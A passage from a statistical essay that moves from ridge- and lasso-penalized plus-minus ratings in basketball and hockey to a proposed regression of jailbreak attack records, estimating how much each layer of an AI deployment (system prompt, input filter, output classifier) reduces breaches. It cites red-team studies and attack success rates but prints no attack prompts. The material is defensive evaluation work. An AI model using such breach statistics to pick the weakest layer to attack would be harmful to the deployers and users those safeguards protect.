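
For one season, the best λ was 2,000. Because Sill weights stints by possessions, this is like adding 2,000 possessions of even scoring to every player's record. Ignoring teammates and opponents, a player with 4,000 possessions would keep two-thirds of his least squares rating, and a player with 200 would keep one-eleventh. In Bayesian terms, the prior puts about 95% of players within 6 points of zero, which Sill finds reasonable.

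Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) later got about the same result with a similar design. In *Dummy RAPM*, they tested ridge ratings on the March and April games of 16 seasons, and the ratings explained 17% to 18% of the variance. Much of the rest is probably luck that no rating could predict.

This kind of test is weaker evidence about individual players than it looks. It checks sums of ratings, so if two teammates always play together, overrating one and underrating the other by the same amount does not change the result. Individual ratings can also change substantially between fits. Adding the penalty to Sill's one-season fit raised Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of players to the 73rd.

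*Lecture 5*, from the same course as the 2024–25 figures, measures how uncertain the rankings are. Ridge put Gilgeous-Alexander first of 569 players. The analysis then refitted the ratings 500 times, each time on a new set of stints drawn at random from the original ones. He came first in only 58 of the refits, and the 95% interval for his rank ran from 1 to about 52. Even when the method can't establish who is best, it can separate some pairs of players with fair confidence. It rated Luka Dončić 3.4 points above Anthony Davis, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.4.

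### From margins to yes-or-no outcomes

Hockey is closer than basketball to pass-fail attack results, because goals are rare while a basketball margin can take many values. Macdonald still used a linear model, fitting it with ridge regression to predict goals per hour in each stretch of play and rating offense and defense separately. Ridge lowered Lidstrom's power-play rating to 1.37 goals per hour and raised Datsyuk's to 0.77, which is far more believable. Most of the ratings he compared were also more consistent from year to year than under least squares, but that is weak evidence that they are right. If the Sedins play together every year, the model can divide credit between them wrongly in the same way each time.

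Macdonald also fitted the model to shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. The standard error of Sidney Crosby's even-strength offensive rating was 0.20 with goals and 0.07 with shots. But the shot model does not measure how well players shoot.

Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2013), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, doubted that a linear model suits such data. Fewer than 2% of the stretches of play in an earlier study by Macdonald contained a goal, so a few scoring stretches dominate the fit, and the usual standard errors assume a bell-shaped error distribution that the data don't have. They instead analyzed only the goals, using 18,154 from four NHL regular seasons, excluding overtime and penalty situations. Their data included 1,467 players, counting goalkeepers.

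For each goal, let q be the probability that it was the home team that scored. The simplest version of the model is

log(q / (1 − q)) = α + (β of the six home players, added up) − (β of the six away players, added up).

The left side is the log odds, which can take any value, so q stays between 0 and 1 whatever the ratings add up to. Each player multiplies the odds that his team scored a given goal by e^β. If two lineups are otherwise even, a player with a β of 0.29 raises his team's odds from 1:1 to about 4:3, or from 50% of the goals to 57%.

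The model estimates which side scored, given that there was a goal. It doesn't account for how often goals are scored, so a player who doubled the scoring rate at both ends would have a β of zero. The three researchers considered modeling the time between goals but doubted that it would be worth the extra assumptions. In an attack record, testers also count failed attempts, so an analyst can model whether a breach happened at all.

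Fitting the model without a penalty in standard software took half an hour and returned numerical errors. Adding players one at a time took hours and found only three who mattered. The fit failed partly because, if a player's team scored every goal that occurred while he was on the ice, raising his β always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. The lineups were also very uneven, with only about 27,000 of more than a million possible pairs of players ever on the ice together for a goal.

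Gramacy and colleagues used a lasso penalty for players, which grows with the absolute value of each β instead of its square. Ridge leaves nearly every rating slightly above or below zero, while the lasso sets a rating to exactly zero unless the evidence for it is strong. They chose the lasso to identify the few players who stand out. They used a ridge penalty for the 30 teams, which they included only as controls, because they had no reason to think that only a few teams mattered. Using the lasso for teams as well made practically no difference.

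The size of the penalty mattered much more. With a light penalty, 98% of players had a nonzero rating. With a heavier one, 36% did, and with the penalty they chose, only about 90 players did. Sill's method of choosing the penalty worked poorly because the goals used for fitting and the goals held out often had few players in common. They instead chose the smallest penalty that stopped players with very little ice time from getting large ratings. A separate Bayesian analysis that estimated the penalty from the data gave about the same value, which is somewhat reassuring, but the choice still depended partly on what a believable list of ratings should look like.

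Adding team effects to the model erased many players' apparent merit. Crosby's rating fell and that of Zdeno Chara, Boston's captain, dropped to zero, while Datsyuk's didn't change. Dwayne Roloson, a goalkeeper who had played for four weak teams, went from zero to strongly positive. With teams in the model, β measures how far a player differs from his team's average, so Chara's zero could mean that he was ordinary, or that Boston was good partly because of him. A follow-up paper, *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression* (Gramacy, Taddy and Tian, 2015), warns that very few players change teams during a season, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. A classifier that only one company deploys would be hard to assess for the same reason.

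The 2013 study also tested whether some pairs of players did better or worse together than their separate ratings implied. Only four pairs had a nonzero effect, and including them barely changed anyone's rating. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of interactions, but a penalty that removes weak effects would also be expected to produce this result when applied to thousands of pairs with a handful of goals each.

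### Open problems in 2026

*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, a September review by Zhou and Guan (2026), still lists teammates who rarely play apart among the difficulties in rating players. Another difficulty is knowing whether a rating will hold when a player changes teams or roles. Shrinkage reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show that a player will contribute as much with different teammates or a different coach. Zhou and Guan suggest fitting ratings to data from before a move and checking them against what happened afterward.

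Some analysts introduce a different error by dropping the columns of players with few minutes but keeping the stints they played in. The model may then credit the remaining players with what the missing ones did. When Watts and colleagues added a count of the missing players on each side, predictions improved in 13 of 16 seasons, though the average error fell by only 0.3%. An attack record that omits one of a deployment's layers could mislead an analyst in the same way.

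Adding up ratings also assumes that players contribute the same amount whoever they play with, and economists have questioned whether the method isolates individual productivity when teammates complement each other. Rating whole lineups would avoid the assumption, but there is too little data on each lineup. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, count more than 600 lineups per team in a season, with the average lineup playing about 17 possessions on offense and 17 on defense. They shrink each lineup's rating toward the sum of its players' ratings from the previous season instead of toward zero. For lineups that had never played together, that sum alone cut the prediction error by about 5% compared with assuming a league-average result. The gain is small, but it suggests that individual ratings help somewhat in predicting how new lineups will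 perform.

The hardest problem may be that coaches don't choose lineups at random. They know who is tired, who practiced well and who matches up well against the opponent, and analysts mostly don't. Zhou and Guan note that a lineup missing from the data might be a bad one or might never have been needed. In their 2015 chapter, Gramacy and colleagues describe a fix in which a coach sends out random teammates whenever a player is on the ice and a random group whenever he is off it. Even the player's raw plus-minus would then measure his own effect. No coach would run a team that way, but an operator could do something similar with a test copy of an AI system.

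## Fitting a contribution model to attack outcomes

An analyst can lay out an attack record much like a basketball season, with attempts in place of stints, layers in place of players and breaches in place of points. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a fit for layered AI defenses, so the model described here is a proposal. Most of its parts have been used elsewhere, including in a study of jailbreaks and in the search for software bugs.

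### One row per attempt

Each attempt takes up one row, with an outcome y that is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Every layer that the operator can switch off has a column, which holds 1 if the layer was on and 0 if it was off. The row also records the base model, the attack family (a group of attacks that work in a similar way) and the harmful request that the attacker wanted answered. A few rows from the invented deployment, with a second base model added, might look like this:

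| Attempt | S | F | C | Base model | Attack family | Request | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B | 2 | 42 | 1 |

If p is the probability of a breach, the model is

g(p) = α + γ + u + β_S·S + β_F·F + β_C·C.

Here α depends on the base model, γ on the attack family and u on the request. The β's are the layer effects, which are negative for layers that prevent breaches. The link function g sets the scale on which the effects add. The reference attack family has a γ of zero.

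The request term u is a random intercept that accounts for some requests being easier to get answered than others. The analyst assumes that these differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation τ that the software estimates from the data. Testers usually try each request many times, and without u the model would treat 20 attempts at one request as 20 independent pieces of evidence, when together they may provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

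The fit picks the values that maximize

Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] − (λ/2)(β_S² + β_F² + β_C²) − (1/2τ²) Σ u².

The first sum runs over attempts. It is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. The middle term is the ridge penalty on the layers. The last sum runs over requests and follows from the bell curve, which pulls each u toward zero in the same way. (Software for such models usually averages over the possible values of u instead of picking the best ones, because this gives a better estimate of τ.)

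The base model and attack family terms carry no penalty. Shrinking α toward zero would pull the predicted breach rate of an undefended model toward 50% if the contribution model adds effects on the log-odds scale, and toward 100% if it adds them on the log scale. Neither is a sensible default. Gramacy and colleagues similarly penalized only the players' terms in their 2015 hockey chapter, because they had plenty of data on teams and game situations and wanted to remove those influences completely from the players' ratings.

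Their chapter also gives each player a baseline rating plus a separate adjustment for each season. Both are penalized, so an adjustment stays at zero unless the goal data clearly support it. An analyst could likewise give each layer a general effect plus a penalized adjustment for each attack family.

By default, many programs divide each column by its standard deviation before applying the penalty, so the layers with the least evidence get the least shrinkage. A layer that was on in 99% of attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.1, against 0.5 for a layer that was on half the time, so its effect would face a penalty about 25 times lighter. Gramacy and colleagues turned the default off for this reason, and an analyst of attack records should do the same.

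### How attack records differ from games

Unlike a basketball player, who spends time on the bench, the base model is always present, since a deployment without one gives no answers. The data can therefore show only how one base model differs from another. If the same 1,000 attacks produce 500 breaches with model A and 300 with model B, B's breach rate is 0.6 times A's, but the data can't show how much of B's performance comes from its safety training. Hockey has a milder form of the problem because the goalkeeper is almost always on the ice. Gramacy and colleagues found that goalkeepers' ratings reflected the strength of the whole team unless the rating model included team terms.

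Zero here is the effect of a layer that does nothing, whereas in a sports model it is the rating of an average player, which is a fair guess about someone who has hardly played. Operators seldom install a layer they expect to be useless, so shrinking toward zero tends to understate layers' effects, most of all for the least-tested layers. If earlier results on similar layers exist, shrinking toward their average would be better.

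Hockey data and attack records differ most in the number of combinations they contain. A given set of players typically stayed on the ice together for only eight seconds, so the hockey seasons include a huge number of different lineups. A deployment, however, may keep the same layers for months. Three switchable layers allow only eight configurations per base model, and most records cover fewer.

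More attempts do not make up for too few configurations. A million attempts on three configurations still give only three breach rates, while the contribution model for one base model and one attack family has four unknowns (the base rate and three layer effects). If the configurations are "None", "S" and "SFC", ridge regression will still return separate numbers for F and C, but the penalty determines how the credit is divided between them.

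Unlike coaches, who cannot replay a game with a different lineup, attack testers can replay the same request, or even the same attack, against every configuration. Comparing configurations on the same request cancels out its difficulty, which removes a lot of noise when some requests are much harder than others.

### Log or log odds

The link function decides what it means for a layer to have the same effect everywhere. On the log scale, adding effects means multiplying breach rates. This matches the invented deployment exactly, because there each layer lets through a fixed share of attacks:

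log 0.5 + log 0.8 + log 0.4 + log 0.25 = log 0.04.

Adding effects on the log-odds scale means multiplying the odds of a breach, p/(1 − p). The next table shows the effect of adding the input filter F in each of the four possible settings.

| Other added layers | Breaches per 1,000 without F | With F | Breaches prevented | Ratio of breach rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
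| S | 400 | 160 | 240 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| C | 125 | 50 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| S and C | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.375 |

F lets through 40% of attacks in every row, so S and C don't interfere with the filter. An analyst using log odds would still see F's odds ratio rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and might mistake this effect of the scale for interference.

Medical statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood pressure treatment that multiplies the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6, both in patients with a 1.5% risk and in patients with a 20% risk. The odds ratio is 0.60 for the low-risk group and 0.55 for the high-risk group. The paper also describes a model in which the ratio of risks is the natural measure for a treatment that prevents harm. An input filter fits that description, because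 it can stop an attack but can't make one succeed. A system prompt fits it less well, since a badly written one might make the base model more compliant.

The wrong scale can cause large errors in predictions for untested configurations. Suppose the record holds only the rows "None", "S", "F" and "C". A log-odds model fits all four perfectly but predicts 23 breaches per 1,000 with all three layers on. The log model predicts 40, which is correct if the layers work independently.

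Another drawback of odds ratios is that when requests differ in difficulty, the overall ratio can differ from the ratio for each request, even if that ratio is the same for every request. Suppose that half the requests succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and that a layer multiplies the odds of success by 0.25 for every request. The two success rates fall to 69% and 3%, and the overall rate falls from 50% to 36%, which is an odds ratio of 0.56. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason, and *On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015) notes that this happens even in randomized trials. An analyst comparing a model's coefficients with raw totals can easily mistake this difference for an error.

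The log link has a serious flaw of its own, because it can predict probabilities above one. Suppose testers try a new attack family only against the full set of layers, and it succeeds 120 times per 1,000 attacks, three times as often as the old one. The log model then triples the rate for the bare model too, predicting 1,500 breaches per 1,000 attacks. A random intercept makes this worse, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and some requests will always have predicted probabilities above one.

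Software can keep the fitted probabilities below one, but it sometimes fails to find the best values within that limit. Williamson, Eliasziw and Fick (2013), in *Log-binomial models*, fitted the log model to more than 7.6 million small tables, each with one three-valued predictor. The standard routine in the statistics program R failed on about 3% of them. In over 200,000 tables, at least one common program missed a good solution that existed. A popular workaround treats the outcomes as counts instead of probabilities, but Williamson and colleagues reject it because it too can give fitted probabilities above one.

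When breaches are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the choice of link hardly matters. It matters most in records that mix bare models with heavily defended ones, which also contain the most information about layers. A reasonable approach is to fit the log-odds model for its stability, convert the results into predicted breach rates for each configuration, and check them against a log fit. If an interaction appears on only one scale, the analyst shouldn't report it as a fact about the layers.

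### A regression on jailbreak results

The closest precedent in AI safety is a regression in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). Twenty-six testers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half text only and half combining text with an image. Every prompt went to four models, which gave 2,904 responses, and 17 annotators rated how harmful each response was.

One study fitted a log-odds model of attack success with terms for the AI model, the prompt format, the attack strategy, the type of harm and the way the prompt combined text and image. It also included random intercepts for annotators and prompts, with standard deviations of 0.66 for annotators and 1.92 for prompts. A prompt one standard deviation above average had nearly seven times the odds of success of an average prompt, which is a strong reason to include a request term.

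GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 19% of prompts, but its adjusted probability of a harmful response was 6.7%. For Pixtral 12B, the raw figure was 62% and the adjusted one 72%. The non-collapsibility just described probably explains most of the gap, because the adjusted figures are for a typical prompt and the raw ones average over all prompts. Averaging GPT-4o's fitted probabilities over the estimated spread of prompts and annotators gives about 8% for prompts with images and 29% for text-only prompts, close to the raw rates of 8% and 30%.

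The study also found an interaction that no change of scale could remove. Text-only prompts succeeded more often than image prompts on GPT-4o but less often on Qwen VL Plus, where the raw success rates were 32% for text-only prompts and 45% for image prompts. Both links increase with the probability, so neither can change which prompt type did better on a given model.

Its standard errors are probably too small. The reported log-likelihood is −16,515, whereas guessing 50% for each of the 2,904 responses would score about −2,013, so the data must have been the 47,408 individual ratings. Up to 17 ratings describe the same response, and the prompt term captures only what all four models' responses to a prompt have in common, not what ratings of the same response share. The standard error for Pixtral's coefficient is 0.07, but a simple calculation that treats each response as one observation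 suggests it should be two or three times larger.

Van Doren and Ford accessed all four models through public interfaces, so each model's coefficient includes the effect of any filters behind the interface. They were not trying to separate layers. They used no ridge penalty, which they hardly needed with so few terms and so many harmful responses.

### A layer with no recorded breaches

A good layer can have no recorded breaches. Statisticians call this separation, because a column in the data perfectly predicts the outcome for some of the rows. Hockey analysts had the same problem with players who were on the ice only for goals their own team scored.

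Suppose the operator has run S and F long enough to know that 160 of every 1,000 attacks get through. It adds C and tries 50 attacks, and all 50 are blocked. (With C's true pass rate of 0.25, this would happen about 13% of the time.) Without a penalty, the fit keeps improving as β_C becomes more negative, so the estimate diverges to minus infinity. The predicted breach rate is then zero, and the software may report an error or print a huge coefficient.

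With a ridge penalty on the log-odds scale, the best estimate satisfies

50 × p = λ × |β_C|.

The left side is the number of breaches the fitted model expects in 50 attempts, and the right side is the penalty's pull toward zero. Choosing λ amounts to assuming how large the layer's odds ratio could plausibly be. The second column of the next table gives this assumption as a 95% range. The last two columns show the predicted breaches per 1,000 attacks with C on, after 50 failed attacks and after 500.

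| Penalty | Assumed range of the odds ratio | After 50 failed attacks | After 500 failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 1/4 to 4 | 51 | 11 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1/16 to 16 | 22 | 4 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1/490 to 490 | 7 | 1 |
| none | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

After 50 failed attacks, the record alone supports any success rate from zero to about 58 per 1,000, and λ determines where in that range the estimate falls. Ten times as much testing lowers all the estimates, but the largest penalized one is still about ten times the smallest. The strongest penalty gives an implausible estimate of 11 per 1,000. If that were the true rate, 500 attacks in a row would all fail only about once in 300 tries. The estimate is this high because the penalty reflects an assumption that C's odds ratio is probably above 1/4, which outweighs fairly good evidence that it isn't.

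Firth's correction is an alternative penalty whose strength follows from the data's structure, so the analyst doesn't have to choose it. In this simple case it amounts to adding half a breach and half a block to the record. The estimate is 0.5/51, or about 10 breaches per 1,000 attacks, after 50 failed attacks and about 1 per 1,000 after 500. These numbers also depend partly on convention. Whatever the method, an analyst reporting a layer with no breaches should give the upper limit alongside the estimate.

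### Choosing the penalty

Sill chose λ for his basketball ratings by predicting games left out of the fit. This approach can fail badly when outcomes are yes-or-no and one of them is rare. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two nearly identical datasets of 100 cases. In both, 9 of the 80 cases in the larger group had the event. Of the 20 cases in the smaller group, none had the event in the first dataset and one did in the second.

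Leave-one-out cross-validation, which searches for the λ that best predicts each omitted case, selected the smallest available value, 0.000001, for the first dataset and the largest, 100, for the second. Both results come from the smaller group. When that group has no events, an unpenalized model predicts its 20 cases perfectly, so any shrinkage makes the score worse. When it has one event, leaving that case out makes the unpenalized model assign zero probability to events in the group. This produces an enormous error on the omitted case, which only heavy shrinkage can reduce.

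In the larger simulations by Šinkovec and colleagues, the λ chosen by leaving cases out was mostly negatively correlated with the λ that would have worked best. When chance makes an effect look large, it tends to still look large with cases left out, so the search applies too little shrinkage. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend fixing λ in advance from a plausible range of odds ratios. In their tests, a range of 1/4 to 4 gave more accurate coefficients than searching did.

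That range may suit medical risk factors, but it is too narrow for AI safeguards. The drop from 86% to 4.4% with Anthropic's first pair of classifiers is an odds ratio of about 1/130. A 95% range just wide enough to include that ratio corresponds to a λ of about 0.16. An analyst who expects layers to be that strong should choose a λ near this value, or shrink estimates toward the average effect of similar layers.

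Predicting held-out data is still worthwhile if the analyst holds out the right units. A random split of attempts puts the same configurations in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by repeating breach rates it has already fitted. An operator usually wants to know what will happen with a combination of layers or a kind of attack that isn't in the record, so the test should hold out whole combinations or kinds of attack.

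Attack families need the same treatment as configurations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested its safeguards with two automated attack methods. One safeguard, a guard model, let through 3% of attempts with the first method and 19% with the second. Against the guard model, 55 attempts succeeded only with the second method and 6 only with the first. Against every other safeguard, far more attempts succeeded only with the first method than only with the second, partly because the first made many more tries per request. The paper warns that when a test uses only one attack family, the safeguard that appears most valuable may be the one most sensitive to the choice of family. Tuning λ on one family would not reveal this problem.

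A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Write down a plausible range for a layer's odds ratio and convert it into a starting value of λ. Try values from a tenth of this to ten times it.
2. Leave out one configuration at a time, fit the model to the rest and predict the breach rate of the missing one. Give every configuration equal weight in the score, however many attempts it has.
3. Leave out one attack family at a time. The fit then has no γ for that family, so estimate γ alone from the family's attempts on the bare model, and use the layer effects from the other families to predict how it does against the defended configurations.
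4. Pick the λ that does best across both tests. If it lies at the edge of the range, or changes greatly when one configuration drops out, go back to the starting value.

With eight configurations, the second step yields only eight scores, and a layer that appears in only one configuration has no data left when that configuration is held out. Many analysts will therefore rely on the starting value of λ, and they should report results for several other values so readers can see which conclusions depend on it.

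### Intervals after shrinkage

Statistical software usually prints a 95% interval that extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. This interval is misleading after ridge regression. The penalty moves the estimate toward zero, so the interval has the wrong center. The penalty also reduces the standard error, so the interval looks precise. If the analyst used the same data to choose λ, the interval also leaves out the uncertainty in that choice.

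For the 50 failed attacks, the usual formula with λ = 2 gives a misleading interval for C's odds ratio, from 0.11 to 0.71. An odds ratio of zero, meaning a classifier that never misses, fits the record better than any value in the interval. Someone who believed the prior before the test could defend the interval as a Bayesian statement, but most readers will take it as a summary of the evidence.

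Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, simulated data in which about 10% of cases had the event. They chose λ by leaving out one case at a time, then checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. This coverage ranged from 26.6% to 98.4% across scenarios for the variable that tended to cause separation, and from 90.9% to 97.1% for another yes-or-no variable. The intervals for layers with few or no breaches therefore deserve the most suspicion.

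Their remedy is to redraw the dataset many times, choose λ separately for each version using a rule meant to make the coefficients accurate, and combine the results into one interval. For the troublesome variable, these intervals contained the truth between 89.7% and 98.7% of the time. Firth's correction did slightly better in most scenarios and needs much less computing.

For attack records, the analyst should draw whole requests at random with replacement, keep every attempt on each one across all configurations, and repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of λ. Doing this several hundred times gives a range for each layer's effect. If the record has 1,000 attempts on 50 requests, drawing single attempts would greatly overstate how much information the record contains.

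Redrawing the data can't measure the uncertainty about a layer with no breaches, because every redrawn version will have none either. The range then shows almost no uncertainty about the layer that testers know least about. Redrawing also doesn't correct the estimate's bias toward zero. It doesn't reflect the small number of configurations either, because every version contains the same ones.

### Finding bugs from crashes

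Software engineers have run regressions on pass-fail records for more than 20 years. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003) tried to locate bugs using reports from ordinary runs of a program. Each report recorded whether the run had crashed and which of many simple conditions had been true during it, such as one variable exceeding another at a certain line. The conditions correspond to defense layers and the crash to a breach.

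Their main test used bc, a calculator program that crashed on about a quarter of large random inputs. They collected 4,390 runs with 30,150 counters each, and fitted a log-odds model with a lasso penalty because they expected nearly all the conditions to be irrelevant. The five largest coefficients all pointed to a single line of code, where one variable was unusually large. A mistake in that line, present since at least 1992, let the program write past the end of a block of memory. For defense layers, ridge is a better choice than lasso because an analyst expects most of the layers to matter.

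The condition that exactly described the mistake ranked only 240th. Many conditions near that line were true in almost the same runs, so several were equally good predictors. The model identified the right place but not the condition that was the cause. According to *FPA-FL* (2017), later researchers tried ridge regression and a mixture of ridge and lasso, partly because such conditions are strongly correlated.

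The original team soon gave up on regression for larger programs. In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, Liblit, Naik and colleagues planted nine bugs in a program that detects plagiarism. None of the regression's top ten conditions was a good predictor of any single bug. Some described special cases of one bug, and others indicated only that the user had typed a long command, which made several different bugs more likely. Similarly, if attacks succeed for several unrelated reasons, a layer's single coefficient averages over them and may not describe any of them well.

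Their replacement compares the crash rate when a condition is true with the crash rate among all runs that reached the same line. It picks the most important condition, discards the runs in which that condition was true, and starts again on the rest. The first eight conditions it chose covered all seven bugs that had caused failures. The comparison resembles a layer's pass rate, and applying it to AI defenses would require a log of how far each attack got.

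Liblit and colleagues also found that their new method could isolate a bug after 10 to 40 failed runs in which the telltale condition was true, regardless of the number of successful runs. A regression on layers may need more failures, but it too is likely to depend more on the number of breaches than on the number of attempts. At the invented deployment's rate of 40 breaches per 1,000 attacks, collecting 10 to 40 breaches would take 250 to 1,000 attempts on the full configuration.

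## Layers that are always deployed together

Suppose the operator of the invented deployment always switches the input filter (F) and the output classifier (C) on and off together. The attack record then covers only four of the eight configurations: 500 breaches per 1,000 attacks with no layers (None), 400 with the system prompt alone (S), 50 with the pair (FC) and 40 with all three (SFC). Adding the pair cuts breaches to a tenth whether or not S is on, so F and C have a joint multiplier of 0.1. The multiplier for S can also be worked out, and is 0.8. But the 0.1 can't be divided between F and C from this record, because the true values of 0.4 and 0.25 produce the same breach rates as 0.2 and 0.5 would.

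Statisticians call such a split non-identifiable, and more attempts on the same four configurations would not determine it. But if neither layer can help an attack succeed, neither multiplier can be above 1, so given the record, neither can be below 0.1.

The Sedin twins are a milder example of the problem in hockey. In the data for Macdonald's earlier least squares model, *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players* (2010), Henrik spent 83% of his ice time with Daniel, and Daniel spent 92% of his with Henrik. Their ratings were 0.42 and 0.71 goals per hour, each with a standard error of about 0.33, so the gap between them was smaller than either standard error. Jacobs warns that basketball players who appear mainly in one stable lineup may have poorly identified ratings even if they play many possessions.

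### Why ridge splits the effect equally

Ridge regression still returns a separate number for each layer. On the log scale, the effects of F and C must add up to log 0.1, or about −2.30. The penalty depends on the sum of their squares, which is

b_F² + b_C² = (b_F + b_C)²/2 + (b_F − b_C)²/2.

The attack results determine the first term on the right but give no information about the second, so the fit sets the difference to zero. Each layer gets −1.15, which is a multiplier of 0.316 before any shrinkage of the total. The true effects, −0.92 and −1.39, fit the record equally well, but their squares add up to 2.76 instead of 2.65, so ridge returns the incorrect equal split.

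The proof for linear ridge regression is short. Let x be the column that F and C share and y the outcomes, both measured from their averages. The fit minimizes

|y − x(b_F + b_C)|² + λ(b_F² + b_C²),

where the first term is the sum of squared errors. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero:

x'(y − x(b_F + b_C)) = λb_F

x'(y − x(b_F + b_C)) = λb_C

The left sides are identical, so b_F = b_C for any λ above zero. Adding the two equations and solving for the total gives

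b_F + b_C = x'y / (x'x + λ/2).

If the analyst had entered the pair as one column, its coefficient would have been x'y/(x'x + λ). Using two columns therefore halves the penalty on the joint effect. When λ equals x'x, for example, the estimated joint effect is half the least squares effect with one column and two-thirds of it with two. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, writes that the coefficients of identical columns add up to the coefficient a single column would have had, but this is exact only if the single column is fitted with half the λ.

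Researchers disagree about whether the equal split is good. Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, call it "very desirable", arguing that if two central defenders always play together, it is "intuitively correct" to say that they contribute equally. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* calls this behavior one of ridge regression's problems. An equal split may be a fair way to share a bonus between two defenders when nobody can tell their contributions apart, but no evidence supports it as an estimate of how either would play with a different partner.

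The split also depends on how the analyst happens to set up the columns. The next table shows the split that a very light penalty would produce from the same attack results.

| How the analyst enters the layers | Multiplier for F | Multiplier for C |
|---|---|---|
| One column each, coded 0 or 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C's column coded 0 or 2, perhaps because it runs twice per request | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| C entered as two columns, one for each of its parts | 0.46 | 0.22 |
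| An extra column for F and C being on together | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| True values | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In the fourth row, the extra column has its own multiplier of 0.46, which brings the product back to 0.1. An analyst who added that column to check whether F and C interact would find an apparent interaction as strong as either layer's effect.

### What a prior contributes

In Bayesian terms, ridge starts with the same bell-curve prior for both layers' effects, and nothing in the record favors one layer over the other. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a definition from a 1979 paper by Dawid, in which a parameter is non-identifiable if the data don't change its probability distribution once the identifiable part of the model is known. Here the data identify the sum of the two log effects but not their difference. *A Bayesian Critique of Rank-Based Methods for Surrogate Marker Evaluation* (2026) shows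 that even with unlimited data, the analyst's final beliefs about the non-identifiable part are the ones the prior implied given the value of the identifiable part.

The equal split can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the prior gives each multiplier a 95% range of 1/130 to 130, as wide as the range of odds ratios suggested earlier for strong classifiers. Even if the testers knew the product was exactly 0.1, the 95% interval for F's multiplier would run from about 0.01 to 10. A prior that excludes multipliers above 1 would narrow this to between 0.1 and 1, so the analyst would learn something about F from the record, but where its multiplier falls within those limits would still depend on the prior.

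*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes cases in which the data can't test an assumption such as "F and C are equally strong". If the models with and without the assumption have the same prior over the identifiable part, the data don't change the odds between the two models.

### Layers that are occasionally apart

Most real records are less extreme, with a few attempts in which only one of the layers was on. A general rule shows how much ridge makes of them. Any table of columns X can be factored as X = UDV'. Each column of V is a combination of layers, such as "F plus C" or "F minus C", and the matching entry of D, called a singular value, measures how much that combination varied across the attempts. Substituting this into the ridge formula gives

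ridge coefficients = V × diag(d/(d² + λ)) × U'y,

as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows in a few lines. Least squares has 1/d in place of d/(d² + λ), so ridge multiplies the least squares estimate of each combination by

d² / (d² + λ).

Combinations of layers that varied a lot across attempts keep nearly all of their estimated effect, and the effect shrinks toward zero as the variation decreases. If F and C were always on together, "F minus C" was zero in every attempt, so its singular value is zero and the estimated difference between the two layers' effects is also zero.

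The next table applies the rule to 1,000 attempts with λ = 50. Some attempts have only F on, the same number have only C on, and half of the rest have both on and half have both off.

| Attempts with F alone (and again with C alone) | Joint effect kept | Difference kept | Condition number | Variance inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| 5 | 91% | 9% | 9.9 | 25 |
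| 50 | 90% | 50% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 83% | 83% | 1 | 1 |

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The variance inflation factor is the variance of a layer's least squares estimate divided by the variance it would have if the layer's column were unrelated to the others. With five solo attempts for each layer, the ridge estimate of the difference between F and C would average 9% of the true difference. The joint effect would look as well measured as before, and a reader who saw only the two coefficients would probably conclude that the layers are about equally good.

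Reducing the penalty would keep more of the difference but also more of the noise. Josephs and Upton (2024), in *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, illustrate this with an invented ten-minute game of three-a-side basketball. Player A is always on the court with B, but B plays one minute without A, and the team is outscored by two points in that minute. Least squares rates A at 2 and B at 0. The other four lineups fix the sum of the two ratings at 2, so how that sum is divided depends entirely on the minute without A. If the team had scored one more basket in that minute, A would have been rated at 0 and B at 2.

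Ridge moves the ratings closer together, to 1.64 and 0.35. Josephs and Upton then add a column for every pair of players, and the ratings for A and B become almost equal, at 0.254 and 0.253. Because A never plays without B, the column for A is identical to the column for the pair AB, and ridge gives both the same coefficient. The model now has 15 coefficients and only five lineups, so the penalty determines most of the result, and the similar ratings are not evidence that A and B are equally good.

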